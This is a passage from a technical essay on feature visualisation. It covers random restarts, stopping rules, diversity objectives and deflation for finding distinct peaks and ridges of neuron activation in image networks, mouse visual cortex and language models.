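Researchers often run one search per unit because they have many units. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, searched for texts that excite sparse autoencoder latents in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One run took about 80 seconds on a single graphics processor, an NVIDIA A40. An autoencoder of the size they used has 16,384 latents for one layer of the model, so one run for each latent would take

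$$16{,}384 \times 80 \text{ seconds} \approx 364 \text{ hours},$$

or 15 days. Ten runs for each would take 152 days, and the model has 26 layers. Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 latents, which takes about 11 hours per method at that speed. Each run already worked on several texts at once, so it was more than a single start.

Searching a dataset scales better than optimisation because one pass over the data gives the activations of thousands of latents at once, whereas optimisation needs a separate search for each latent.

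Limited compute can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and Ponce made 792,000 runs on an image network by studying only 360 units. With a fixed amount of compute, a researcher can cover many units once or a few units thoroughly, and most visualization researchers have chosen to cover many.

### The chance of missing a peak

Mathematicians use the name multistart for repeated local searches from random starting points. In *Stochastic Global Optimization Methods Part I*, Rinnooy Kan and Timmer call it a "folklore method" and point out that methods of this kind give up any absolute guarantee of success, so multistart offers only a probability of success.

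Suppose that a share $p$ of all starts lies in a peak's basin. One run misses the peak with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Lagaris and Tsoulos (2007), in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization*, derive this from the volume of the basin. Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so Törn, in *Global Optimization*, suggests assuming a minimum size for the basin, according to how ambitious the search is. For a 95% chance of finding a basin of that size, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, which for small basins is roughly $3/p$:

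| Share of starts in the basin | Runs for a 95% chance of finding it | Time for one latent at 80 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 14 | 19 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 39 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 79 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 6.6 hours |

At 59 runs per latent, a layer of 16,384 latents would occupy one graphics processor for almost two and a half years.

We can use the same formula to estimate how large the other basins could be when every run ends at one peak. For nine runs, setting $(1-p)^9 = 0.05$ gives $p = 0.28$. If the other basins together held more than 28% of the starts, all nine runs would end at this peak less than 5% of the time, so we can exclude that at 95% confidence. Smaller basins remain quite possible, since nine runs have a 63% chance of missing a basin that holds 5% of the starts.

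A few restarts per neuron are more informative when the question is about neurons in general. Suppose each of 100 neurons has a second peak with a 5% basin. Nine runs would find it with probability $1 - 0.95^9 = 0.37$, so about 37 of the neurons would show a disagreement. If none did, we could be nearly certain that most neurons don't have a second peak of this size, although any single neuron might still have one. At 80 seconds each, all 900 runs would take 20 hours.

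### How probable is a single peak?

The probability that a neuron has only one peak depends on how likely a single peak seemed before the runs, which a confidence level does not take into account. Nehzati and Cussen (2026), in *Inference From Random Restarts*, worked out the mathematics for economic models, where researchers also restart a solver and take agreement between runs as a sign that the solution is unique.

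Let $\pi$ be the prior probability of a single peak, not counting peaks whose basins are so thin that random starts never hit them. If there are several peaks, assume that the basin of the one we found is equally likely to have any share between 0 and 1. After $n$ runs that agree, the probability of a single peak is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)/(n+1)}.$$

If nine runs all agree, a prior probability of 50% rises to 91%, 10% rises to 53%, and 1% rises to only 9%. Erhan and colleagues were surprised when most of their runs agreed, so their prior probability was presumably low. Even complete agreement among nine runs would not necessarily have convinced them about any one neuron.

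When runs keep reaching the same peak, evidence that its basin is large builds up much faster than evidence that it is the only one, because another basin can always be too small to have shown up yet. Suppose that, before any runs, the basin is equally likely to hold any share of the starts. After 100 runs that all reach the same peak, the probability that the basin holds at least 95% of the starts is 99.4%. But if the chance of there being only one peak was 1% beforehand, it would rise to only about 50%.

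### Estimating the peaks nobody has found

If the runs end at several peaks, how often they reach the same ones helps to estimate how many peaks are missing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will find a new peak is the number of peaks found by exactly one run, divided by the total number of runs. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

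Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, a report that became a journal article in 1987, used Bayes' theorem instead. They assumed beforehand that every number of peaks is equally probable and that, for any given number, every division of the starts among the basins is equally probable. If $n$ runs have found $w$ different peaks, the expected total number of peaks is

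$$\frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2},$$

and the expected share of starts that lead to unseen peaks is

$$\frac{w(w+1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The probability that the runs have already found every peak is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{w} \frac{n-1-i}{n-1+i}.$$

The estimates can differ widely for nine runs:

| How often the runs found each peak | Chance of a new peak, Good–Turing | Chance of a new peak, Bayesian | Expected total | Probability that all are found |
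|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | 2.8% | 1.3 | 78% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0% | 17% | 6 | 21% |
| 7, 1, 1 | 22% | 17% | 6 | 21% |

The Bayesian formulas depend only on the number of runs and the number of different peaks, so they give the same answer whether nine runs reach three peaks 3, 3 and 3 times or 7, 1 and 1 times. The Good–Turing estimate distinguishes these cases, and two peaks found only once do suggest that there are more to find. But the estimate is crude with so few runs. If all nine reach the same peak, it gives a zero chance of a new one, although the data can't exclude other basins with a combined share of 28%.

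Boender and Rinnooy Kan suggest stopping when the expected total, rounded to a whole number, equals the number of peaks found. Lagaris and Tsoulos write this rule as

$$\frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2} - w \le \frac{1}{2},$$

which is the same as $n \ge 2w^2 + 3w + 2$. A researcher who keeps finding the same peak may stop after 7 runs, one who has found three peaks needs 29 runs, and one who has found ten needs 232. Nine agreeing runs therefore satisfy the rule, even though the same theory leaves a 22% chance that another peak exists.

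Lagaris and Tsoulos tested the rule on functions whose minima they could count. With this rule, the search found all 49 minima of one function, but on a function of four variables with 100 minima, it stopped after finding 12 on average. Many of the second function's basins were presumably small, so most runs landed in the same few large ones, and these repeats triggered the rule. With one of Lagaris and Tsoulos's own rules, the search found 95 of the 100 minima but evaluated the function about 1,100 times as often.

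Another of Boender and Rinnooy Kan's rules depends on how many runs a new peak is worth. If it is worth $c$ runs, the search should continue as long as the chance of finding one on the next run is above $1/c$. With $c = 100$, a researcher who has found one peak stops after 15 runs, and one who has found three stops after 36. Choosing $c$ explicitly seems better than picking nine or ten runs by habit.

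According to its maker, Artelys, the general optimisation solver Knitro by default stops restarting when it is unlikely to find new local solutions, or when it reaches a preset number of runs.

### One long run or many short ones

Once a plain ascent reaches a peak, the rest of its steps are wasted. Suppose a researcher has enough compute for ten times as many steps as one climb takes on the neuron with peaks at $u$ and $v$. If we ignore starts that never move, one long run has a 52% chance of finding the higher peak, while the chance that at least one of ten separate runs finds it is $1 - 0.48^{10}$, or 99.9%.

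Runs that are too short don't reach a peak. Halfway through a climb from a faint random start, the leading pattern has only doubled in strength, and the picture still looks like noise. Twenty runs that stop there take as much computation as ten complete ones and reveal no peaks.

A fixed number of steps can also hide one peak and not another. From a start dominated by 0.0026 of $u$, the climb takes about 128 units of time (steps multiplied by step size). From a start dominated by the same amount of $v$, it takes about 160, because the neuron responds less strongly to $v$. If every run stops at 140 units, the runs towards $u$ have finished, but the runs towards $v$ still give pictures that look like noise. A researcher who discards those pictures as failures would conclude that the neuron has one peak.

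It makes sense to run a few long searches first, see when their activation levels off, and use that number of steps for the restarts. Another option is to start many searches, drop those with low activation after a while, and continue the rest. This saves steps if the aim is to find the highest peak, but it may drop the runs that would have found other peaks.

Restarts have a theoretical advantage over longer runs. The textbook chapter *Local Search* explains that they turn a search that sometimes finds a solution into one that always does if it runs for long enough, provided that a solution exists. The chapter also describes partial restarts, which randomise only some of the variables, perhaps 10%. These are often effective, but the guarantee no longer applies because each new start depends on the last result. For a picture, the change may also be too small to reach a different peak. If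 we replace a tenth of the pixels in the pattern $v$ with faint noise, the image is still mostly $v$, and the ascent returns to the same peak.

### When two results are the same peak

All these calculations assume that we can tell whether two runs have ended at the same peak. This is hard if the landscape has a ridge. The uneven energy model of a complex cell, with weights 1 and 0.9, has only two peaks, $g_1$ and $-g_1$, on a ridge where the activation never drops below 0.9. At phase $\varphi$, the slope along the ridge is $0.1\sin 2\varphi$ in size. With a step size of 0.1, the gain per step is therefore at most

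$$0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.001.$$

If the search stops when the gain falls below 0.001, it stops almost as soon as it reaches the ridge. Ten restarts would then produce ten different phases, which a researcher could mistake for ten peaks when there are only two. A stricter threshold would let every run continue to one of the two peaks, but the climb along the ridge is slow. From a phase of 60 degrees, it takes about 230 steps to come within one degree of the peak. The search removes unrelated patterns from the picture about ten times as fast, so the picture looks finished long before the search has converged.

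Nehzati and Cussen count two results as the same solution if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance. A smaller tolerance can split one solution into several. Rinnooy Kan and Timmer note the opposite problem, that a computer of finite accuracy can't separate two minima that lie very close together, so they assume that any two minima are at least a certain distance apart.

The best check is probably to continue both runs with smaller steps and see whether they move closer together. If they don't, one can look for a path between the two pictures that keeps the activation high. The path may need to curve, because the activation can drop along a straight line between two pictures even when both lie on the same level ridge.

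In problems with few variables, one can avoid finding the same peak repeatedly. Rinnooy Kan and Timmer describe methods that draw many random points, discard those with poor values, group the rest by distance and start only one search in each group. This seems hopeless for random images, because two images of 150,528 entries drawn evenly around zero are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the images don't form groups of neighbours.

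### Every share depends on the starts

A basin's share $p$ is the fraction of starts that lead to its peak, so it depends on how the researcher draws the starts. For the neuron with peaks at $u$ and $v$, 52% of the moving starts lead to $u$ if they come from the whole sphere. If every start contains positive amounts of both patterns, the figure is 57%. If every start is a slightly noisy copy of $v$, it is practically zero. Boender and Rinnooy Kan point out that their formulas work for any distribution of starts, as long as one measures the basins by that distribution.

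This limits what we can conclude from the nine starts of Erhan and colleagues, because all their pixels were positive. Inputs with all 784 pixels positive make up only one part in $2^{784}$ of the sphere of inputs, or about $10^{-236}$. A basin could cover a large share of the sphere and still have had a tiny share of these starts.

No number of restarts helps if the share is zero, because then $(1-p)^n = 1$ for every $n$. This may have happened in economics. Nehzati and Cussen recount that a well-known 1994 study of competing firms reached the same solution from several starts, and its authors concluded that multiple solutions didn't seem to be a problem. Later researchers found up to nine solutions in a closely related model. They also proved that the 1994 algorithm can systematically fail to reach some kinds of solution, however many times it is restarted.

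## Starting points and objectives that lead to different peaks

Random restarts miss a peak if none of them starts in its basin, so researchers have also tried choosing the starting images and changing the objective to favor images that differ from one another. Either change can produce more varied images, but further tests are needed to tell whether they come from separate peaks.

### Starting from averages of photographs

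Nguyen and colleagues called their 2016 method multifaceted feature visualization. For a class output of CaffeNet, it works as follows:

1. Run all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network, and record the 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer for each.
2. Compress each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 and then to two, so that photographs the network treats as similar lie close together on a flat map.
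3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Start one ascent from each of the ten averages.

For the "grocery store" output, some ascents produced rows of fruit and vegetables in different colours, one produced a cashier, and one produced the front of a shop seen from its car park. For "bell pepper", the pictures included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green ones on the plant and on a cutting board. For "bow tie", they included cats wearing bow ties.

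Averaging keeps what the photographs have in common. If all 15 show blue above green, the average does too, while a detail that appears in only one photograph keeps a fifteenth of its strength. Nguyen and colleagues also tried averages of 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs and found that 15 worked best. The 1,300 photographs were divided into ten clusters, so a typical cluster has about 130 members and an average of 200 has to include other facets. The ascents followed the colours of the average more closely than its outlines. In the pictures for "cheeseburger" and "milk can", the object came out smaller than the one faintly visible in the starting image.

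The method can start an ascent only in a facet that the photographs contain. For neurons in hidden layers, which have no class of their own, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that excited the neuron most. If every photograph of a facet excites the neuron even slightly less than those 1,000 do, the method never starts from that facet.

Gradient ascent can lose a facet even when it starts from that facet's average image. In one case, it started from a stuffed pepper and ended at a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising images whose late-layer activations moved away from those of the starting average, but their first experiments showed no improvement.

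The number of pictures also doesn't show how many facets the neuron has. Ten clusters give ten pictures whether the neuron has two facets or fifty, and Nguyen and colleagues describe finding the true number as an open problem. Ten different pictures may not come from ten separate peaks, either. Peppers come in many colours between green and red, so the pictures of differently coloured peppers could lie along one ridge, and nobody looked for a path between them.

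Some of the pictures depend a good deal on the starting point and the regulariser. For two of the "grocery store" pictures, the network's top class was a fruit (custard apple for one, fig for the other), and "grocery store" came second. Many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit, so these pictures do reflect the data. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, an ascent without a regulariser would surely have made "grocery store" the most probable class.

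### Rewarding a batch for its differences

A diversity term changes the objective instead of the start. The researcher optimises several pictures at once and adds a reward for how much they differ. In *Feature Visualization*, the reward depends on each picture's style, which Olah and colleagues measure with a technique from software that repaints photographs in the manner of an artist. Let $A_i(p)$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $p$ in one layer of the network. The Gram matrix of the picture has the entries

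$$G_{ij} = \sum_p A_i(p)\,A_j(p).$$

An entry is large if filters $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same places. For example, a high value for a filter that detects brown and one that detects fine lines suggests brown fur. The diversity term compares the matrices of every two pictures $a$ and $b$ in the batch:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\|G_a\|\,\|G_b\|}.$$

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers. It is 1 if two pictures have the same style and smaller if their styles differ, so the search increases $C$ by making the styles less alike.

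For one neuron, gradient ascent without the diversity term produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which wrongly suggested that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

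The term produced images of several kinds of ball for a neuron in a later layer, and of cats, foxes and cars for the polysemantic neuron.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the term that pushes pictures to differ can add unrelated things to them, such as eyes. It can also separate pictures in unnatural ways, without neatly dividing footballs from tennis balls, for example. Starting the search from photographs can separate facets more naturally.

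### Why a diversity term adds things the neuron doesn't need

The neuron with a peak of height 1 at the pattern $u$ and a peak of height 0.8 at $v$ shows how unrelated material gets into a picture. Keep one picture at $u$, and let a second one start close by and maximise

$$a(x) + \lambda\,\|x - u\|.$$

If the second picture moves away from $u$ by a small angle $\theta$, its activation falls by about $1.5\,\theta^2$, but the diversity term adds about $\lambda\theta$ to the objective. For small angles the gain is larger than the loss, so even a weak diversity term moves the picture off the peak. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a picture that moves towards $v$ stops 6.4 degrees from $u$, where the activation is still 0.98. This point is on the slope, not on a new peak or a ridge.

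With $\lambda$ above about 0.67, the term is strong enough to push the picture down through the dip between the peaks and up the other side. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the picture ends 11 degrees past $v$, at a mixture of $v$ and a faint negative of $u$, with an activation of 0.76. The negative of $u$ adds nothing to the activation and is there only because it makes the second picture less like the first.

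Removing the diversity term and continuing the ascent distinguishes the two cases. The picture on the slope returns to $u$, while the picture beyond $v$ loses its trace of $u$ and settles at $v$, which confirms that the search has found a second peak.

### The smallest distance and the average distance

Cadena and colleagues wanted pictures that cover all the inputs a unit responds to, including every phase of a complex cell. They start a batch of $n$ pictures from white noise and maximise

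$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

The first sum is the activation. The second is a regulariser, where $P(x_i)$ is the likelihood of the picture under PixelCNN++, a model of natural images. The last term rewards only the smallest distance between any two pictures, where $d$ is the distance between their activations in the preceding layer.

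Cadena and colleagues chose the smallest distance because a high average doesn't ensure that the pictures cover the ridge. For example, six pictures on the circle of phases could form two piles of three at opposite phases, or they could sit 60 degrees apart. In the piles, nine of the 15 pairs are 180 degrees apart and six are identical, so the average is 108 degrees. With even spacing, six pairs are 60 degrees apart, six are 120 and three are 180, which also averages 108 degrees. Cadena and colleagues write that the piles have the higher average when there are more than four pictures, but on a perfect circle the two arrangements tie. They also tie on squared straight-line distance. On ordinary straight-line distance, even spacing has the higher average, 1.49 against 1.20 for a circle of radius 1.

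Even a tie in the distance term is a problem, because the activation then decides which arrangement wins. For the complex cell with weights 1 and 0.9, six pictures in two piles at the peaks $g_1$ and $-g_1$ have a total activation of 6, while six evenly spaced pictures have a total of 5.7. The average squared distance is the same for both arrangements, so a term based on it leaves the piles ahead however large $\lambda$ is. If the term uses the smallest distance instead, it is zero for the piles and 1 for the evenly spaced pictures, so even spacing wins as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3.

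The method worked on the model complex cell of Hubel and Wiesel. Four of six plain searches had ended at the same picture, but with $\lambda = 2$ the six pictures showed six evenly spaced phases. Larger values made the pictures worse because the search traded activation for more distance. Cadena and colleagues therefore try values of $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and keep the largest one at which the average activation stays above a threshold, which is 80% of the maximum for the model cell and 90% for units in real networks.

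### Ridges in an image classifier

In VGG-19, an image classifier, the method found much more varied pictures than random restarts had. For all 256 units in one of the earlier layers, the smallest distance between pictures at least doubled, and for some units it became 100 times as large, while the average activation fell by no more than 10%.

The factor of 100 could come from a modest change, because if plain searches all end at nearly the same picture, the smallest distance between them is close to zero. But Cadena and colleagues also ran the method on a network with the same structure and random weights, scaled the results in the same way, and found that its units allowed much less variety. The variety in VGG-19 was therefore mostly learned.

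Two further tests suggest that many of these pictures lie along ridges. The first concerns units that respond to a texture, such as one that responds most to a dark grid on a brighter background, at any position and angle. Cadena and colleagues optimised a texture twice as large as the image area that affects such a unit, so that every crop from it would excite the unit. For a fair number of units, the crops excited the unit about as strongly as the six separate pictures did. Sliding the crop by one pixel changes the picture only slightly, so a series of such steps leads from one picture to a very different one while the activation generally stays high.

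The second test is for units that respond to a shape, such as a circle in the lower half of the image, but tolerate changes in its colour and size. The researchers averaged each of the 15 possible pairs of pictures and restored their contrast. These averages still excited the shape units strongly, so activation is high halfway between two pictures as well as at both ends. The averages excited texture units much less, as we would expect on a curved ridge, where the dark bands of one picture can cancel the bright bands of another.

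Early layers of ResNet-50 gave less varied pictures at the same threshold. Almost none of their units accepted every crop of a texture, but averages of pairs worked well. Two networks trained on the same photographs can therefore have differently shaped ridges.

### Twenty pictures for each mouse neuron

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, applied a similar objective to living neurons. On the first day they showed a mouse 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in its primary visual cortex. Overnight they trained networks to predict the responses and used the predictions to optimise pictures for those neurons. The next day they showed the pictures to the same mouse and recorded from the same neurons.

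For each neuron they first found one best image by gradient ascent. They then made 20 copies of it, added different noise to each, and changed all 20 together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{20} \max\!\left(0.85 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\, 0\right) - \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to picture $i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the predicted response to the best image, and $d$ is the distance in pixels. A picture is penalized only if its response falls below 85% of the best one, so the search can lower responses by up to 15% to make the pictures differ more from one another. For each neuron, the researchers kept the set produced with the largest $\lambda$ at which all 20 pictures stayed above 85%.

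Across 500 real neurons in eight mice, the varied pictures evoked on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the predicted 85%. Population activity in the mice's visual cortex also distinguished the pictures. From it, a classifier correctly identified which of two varied pictures a mouse was seeing in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best evidence that these neurons have ridges comes from a comparison with control pictures. The researchers made one set of controls by changing the best image in other directions, and chose another set from natural photographs. Every control was closer to the best image than any of the varied pictures, yet the synthetic controls drew only 55% of the response to the varied pictures, and the natural ones 63%. On a round peak, the closer pictures would have excited the neuron more. The varied pictures evidently differed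 from the best image in the few directions in which the neuron's response stays high.

Many neurons required a fixed pattern in one part of their receptive field but tolerated any crop from a particular texture in the other. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. Pictures they built this way drew 86% of the response to freely optimised ones, while pictures made entirely from crops of a texture drew only 31%. For these neurons too, sliding the crop while the fixed part stays in place moves the picture along a ridge.

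Photographs alone would have been a poor source of such pictures. Ding and colleagues searched 41 million crops of photographs, and only 0.006% of them reached 85% of the best predicted response. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops, and these were less varied than the optimised pictures. A method that starts from averages of strongly exciting photographs would have had few photographs to average.

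All 20 pictures start beside one peak, so the search tends to explore the area around it and could miss a separate peak across a deep valley. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the search from white noise for 97 neurons, and the new sets of pictures closely resembled the old ones. This is evidence against a second, very different peak in most of these predicted neurons. But they judged the resemblance by comparison with other neurons' pictures, so they could have missed an occasional second peak.

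Most of the recordings came from neurons for which the search had found unusually varied pictures. Across all 10,228 neurons analysed, the diversity of these pictures ranged continuously from the level of simulated simple cells to that of simulated complex cells. A smaller set of recordings from randomly chosen neurons agreed with the main results.

### Deflation

A diversity term penalizes similarity among pictures that are optimized together. Deflation instead finds solutions one at a time. After finding one, it changes the problem so that this is no longer a solution, then searches again from the same starting point. Researchers developed deflation for equations in mathematics and physics, but the idea can also be used to find peaks.

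Suppose we want to solve $(x-1)(x-3) = 0$ and have found the solution 1. Dividing by $x-1$ leaves $x - 3 = 0$, so the next search can only find 3. Farrell, Birkisson and Funke (2014), in *Deflation techniques for finding distinct solutions of nonlinear partial differential equations*, extend this to equations whose unknown is a whole function. If $x_1$ solves $F(x) = 0$, the new equation is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\|x - x_1\|^p} + \sigma\right) F(x) = 0,$$

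where $p$ is at least 1 and $\sigma$ is a constant called the shift. Near $x_1$ the fraction grows without limit, which cancels the fall of $F$ to zero, so $x_1$ no longer looks like a solution. All other solutions remain.

The shift keeps the search from accepting a point that isn't a solution. Without it, the factor shrinks almost to zero far from $x_1$. In one example from Farrell and colleagues, the search went to about −120 million and reported a solution there, although the original equation had none nearby. With a positive shift, the new equation behaves like the original one far from $x_1$. The method still doesn't guarantee that a search will find all solutions, or even another one.

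Applying this directly to a neuron would mean looking for inputs where the slope is zero. Most of these can be saddle points rather than maxima, as they are for the neuron that cubes its responses to ten patterns.

Tarek and Huang (2022), in *Simplifying deflation for non-convex optimization*, offer a version that suits peaks better. They leave the objective alone and add a constraint, which they show to be equivalent to a minimum distance from the known solution:

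$$\|x - x_1\| \ge r.$$

The search then climbs as usual but can't enter a ball of radius $r$ around the first peak. If it ends strictly outside the ball, the constraint didn't stop it, so the result is also a solution of the original problem. If it ends on the ball's surface, deflation has failed to find a different solution.

For the neuron with peaks at $u$ and $v$, an excluded ball of radius 0.5 around $u$ has its surface 29 degrees from $u$, still well inside the first basin. An ascent toward $u$ stops at the surface, at an activation of at most 0.76. The researcher can tell that this is not a peak because its distance from $u$ is exactly 0.5. The ball covers the saddle only if its radius is above 0.87. With a radius that large, an ascent that reaches the surface with at least a little of $v$ in the image slides along it and climbs to $v$. Since $v$ is 1.41 from $u$, a radius above 1.41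 would exclude $v$ too.

On a level ridge, this kind of deflation has no natural stopping point. Banning a ball around one phase of a complex cell still lets the next search stop just outside it, at another phase that is an equally good maximum. Charalampidis, Kevrekidis and Farrell (2016) faced the same difficulty in *Computing stationary solutions of the two-dimensional Gross-Pitaevskii equation with Deflated continuation*, which studies an equation for gases so cold that their atoms share one quantum state. Shifting the phase of any solution gives another solution, so each one belongs to a ring of solutions. The researchers measured the distance between solutions by comparing the strength of the wave at each place, which doesn't depend on phase. This removed the whole ring at once, and the searches found many previously unknown solutions.

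They still missed a handful of solutions, which the researchers found by starting from known solutions of a simpler version of the equation. Deflation and well-chosen starts can therefore complement each other.

Deflation can also distort its results. Panici, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Deflation Techniques for Stellarator Equilibrium and Optimization*, used it to design stellarators, machines that hold hot plasma in twisted magnetic fields. When they set the shift too low, the push for different solutions outweighed the physics and produced absurd shapes, such as surfaces that nearly cut through one another. In their searches for plasma equilibria, they removed the deflation factor after each search, solved the original problem starting from the result, and kept the new solution. People who visualize neurons could likewise remove any diversity term and optimize again from each result.

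### Which techniques find new peaks?

None of these techniques is limited to finding new peaks, and the most thorough experiments have mostly found ridges:

| Technique | Where each search starts | What a different picture may be |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster averages (Nguyen and colleagues) | average of 15 photographs | another peak, or another point on the same ridge |
| Style diversity (*Feature Visualization*) | random noise | another peak, a point on a ridge or a point on a slope |
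| Smallest distance (Cadena and colleagues) | white noise | the same three, with good evidence of ridges for many units |
| Smallest distance with a floor of 85% (Ding and colleagues) | the best image plus noise | usually a point on the ridge around that image |
| Deflation with a minimum distance (Tarek and Huang) | any, even the same one each time | another peak, if the search ends away from the banned ball |

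Starting from cluster averages has an advantage over adding a diversity term. The ascent climbs the ordinary objective, including its regulariser, so a completed run ends at a peak or a ridge of that objective. With a diversity term, a completed run can end on a slope of the ordinary objective. Cadena and colleagues and Ding and colleagues studied the images they produced with the term still active, which is reasonable for mapping a ridge but not for counting peaks.

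To count peaks, one can remove the diversity term and continue gradient ascent from each picture. If a picture converges to the first one, it was on the same hill. If it settles somewhere else, it has reached either a separate peak or another point on a level ridge, and searching for a path between the two can help decide which. On a slightly uneven ridge, this test discards the variety that Cadena and colleagues were looking for, because every picture moves to one of the ridge's few peaks.

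One can also look for a ridge directly, as Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues do in *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*, by learning a continuous family of pictures to which a neuron gives the same response. Ding and colleagues applied the method by training a small network to turn each position on a loop into a picture, so that every picture excites the neuron and distant positions give different pictures. The picture changes smoothly with position, so the pictures form one connected set. If the neuron's activation stays high all the way round, the loop is a ridge.

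*Learning and aligning single-neuron invariance manifolds in visual cortex*, by Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, criticises finite sets of pictures as isolated measurements from something continuous. This objection is fair for a complex cell. But if a neuron has two separate peaks, a connected family of images, such as a loop, can include both only by passing through the valley of weaker responses between them.

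### What counts as different

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask how far apart two pictures should be and by which measure of similarity. The choice of measure largely determines what a search can find. Two phases of the same grating are far apart when measured in pixels, so a pixel-based diversity term moves pictures along the ridge of a complex cell. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* uses the Gram matrix, which sums over all positions and so hardly changes when a texture shifts. It gives almost no reward for a new phase and instead pushes pictures towards new colours and textures. Like the measure that Charalampidis and colleagues chose, it treats the whole ring of phases as one solution.

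Tausani and colleagues searched for pictures that differed as much as possible while keeping a ResNet-50 class output near its peak activation, and they compared several measures of difference on the same outputs. Maximizing the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximizing the difference in a middle layer's activations changed the texture, and using a late layer changed the object's pose. No single measure produced all of these changes.

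The choice of distance measure mattered less for mouse neurons. Ding and colleagues replaced pixel distance with the difference between the whole recorded population's responses, and again obtained similar pictures. This may be because neurons in the primary visual cortex belong to an early stage of vision and tolerate fewer kinds of change than a class output does.

### How much activation a picture may lose

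The permitted loss matters as much as the measure. For the neuron with peaks of height 1 and 0.8 and a saddle of 0.62 between them, a lower floor changes the answer twice:

- With a floor of 0.85, every permitted picture lies around $u$. A search can never report $v$, however long it runs.
- With a floor of 0.75, the permitted pictures form two separate groups, one around each peak.
- With a floor of 0.6, the two groups join, and pictures of $u$ and $v$ look like two ends of one ridge.

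Which peaks are accepted also depends on whether the floor applies to each picture or to the average. Ding and colleagues required 85% from every picture, which rules out a peak of height 0.8. Cadena and colleagues required an average of 90%. Five pictures at $u$ and one at $v$ average 97%, so their rule would accept the lower peak.

Tausani and colleagues set no minimum activation. Their search weighs difference against activation, and when they measured difference in pixels, their pictures lost an average of 34% of the activation. At that activation level, some peaks that are separate at 85% may be connected.

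Allowing pictures to fall short of the maximum activation creates variety even when there is only one round peak. The linear neuron $u \cdot x$ has no ridge, but if each picture may lose 15% of the activation, it can point 32 degrees away from $u$. In a space with many dimensions, 20 pictures can all deviate in different directions, so that any two are 45 degrees apart. This is a large difference in pixels, though it may be only faint noise. Regularisers remove some of this variation, and Ding and colleagues also subtract a baseline. Their diversity index is zero at the average distance they calculated for ideal simple cells and one at the distance for ideal complex cells, so a neuron scores above zero only if its pictures vary more than those of an ideal simple cell.

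## The same search in text

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. An image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but no token lies partway between "cat" and "dog", so researchers looking for a text that excites a neuron replace whole tokens. These searches often get stuck. In one test, 60 runs on the same neuron ended with activations from 2.4 to 10.2.

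### Peaks among separate tokens

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Gradient ascent can change these numbers smoothly, but the result need not be the embedding of any real word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small model they had trained on image captions. The optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest real word, where 1 would mean the same direction. When these words replaced the embeddings, the neurons responded less than they did to the best phrases from the captions.

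Another approach, which worked better, was to put a weighted mixture of all words at each position and gradually force each mixture towards a single word. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best phrase in the captions was about horse racing and had an activation of 9.45. The optimised phrase combined words for horses and motorbikes and reached 13.32. Like the neuron that adds two ReLUs, this one responded more strongly to a blend of two facets, and the best caption phrase showed only one of them.

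Later methods mostly search among the tokens directly. A local maximum is then a prompt, meaning a text given to the model, whose activation no single swap can raise. Suppose an invented neuron responds to two-token prompts as follows:

| First token | Second token "short" | Second token "example" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 3 | 1 |
| "for" | 1 | 5 |

A search that reaches "in short" stops there, because changing either token lowers the activation from 3 to 1. If the search could change both tokens at once, it would go straight to "for example", and "in short" would no longer be a local maximum. Whether a prompt is a local maximum therefore depends on the moves the search allows. In images, by contrast, a preconditioner changes the moves but not the local maxima.

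A real prompt has far more neighbours. The model Pythia-12B has about 50,000 tokens in its list, so a prompt of 12 tokens has about 600,000 neighbours that differ in one token. Trying them all at every step would be slow, so the search uses the gradient to choose which ones to try. If $E_i$ is the embedding of the present token, $E_j$ that of a possible replacement, and $\partial a/\partial x_p$ the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $p$, the estimated change in activation is

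$$(E_j - E_i) \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_p}.$$

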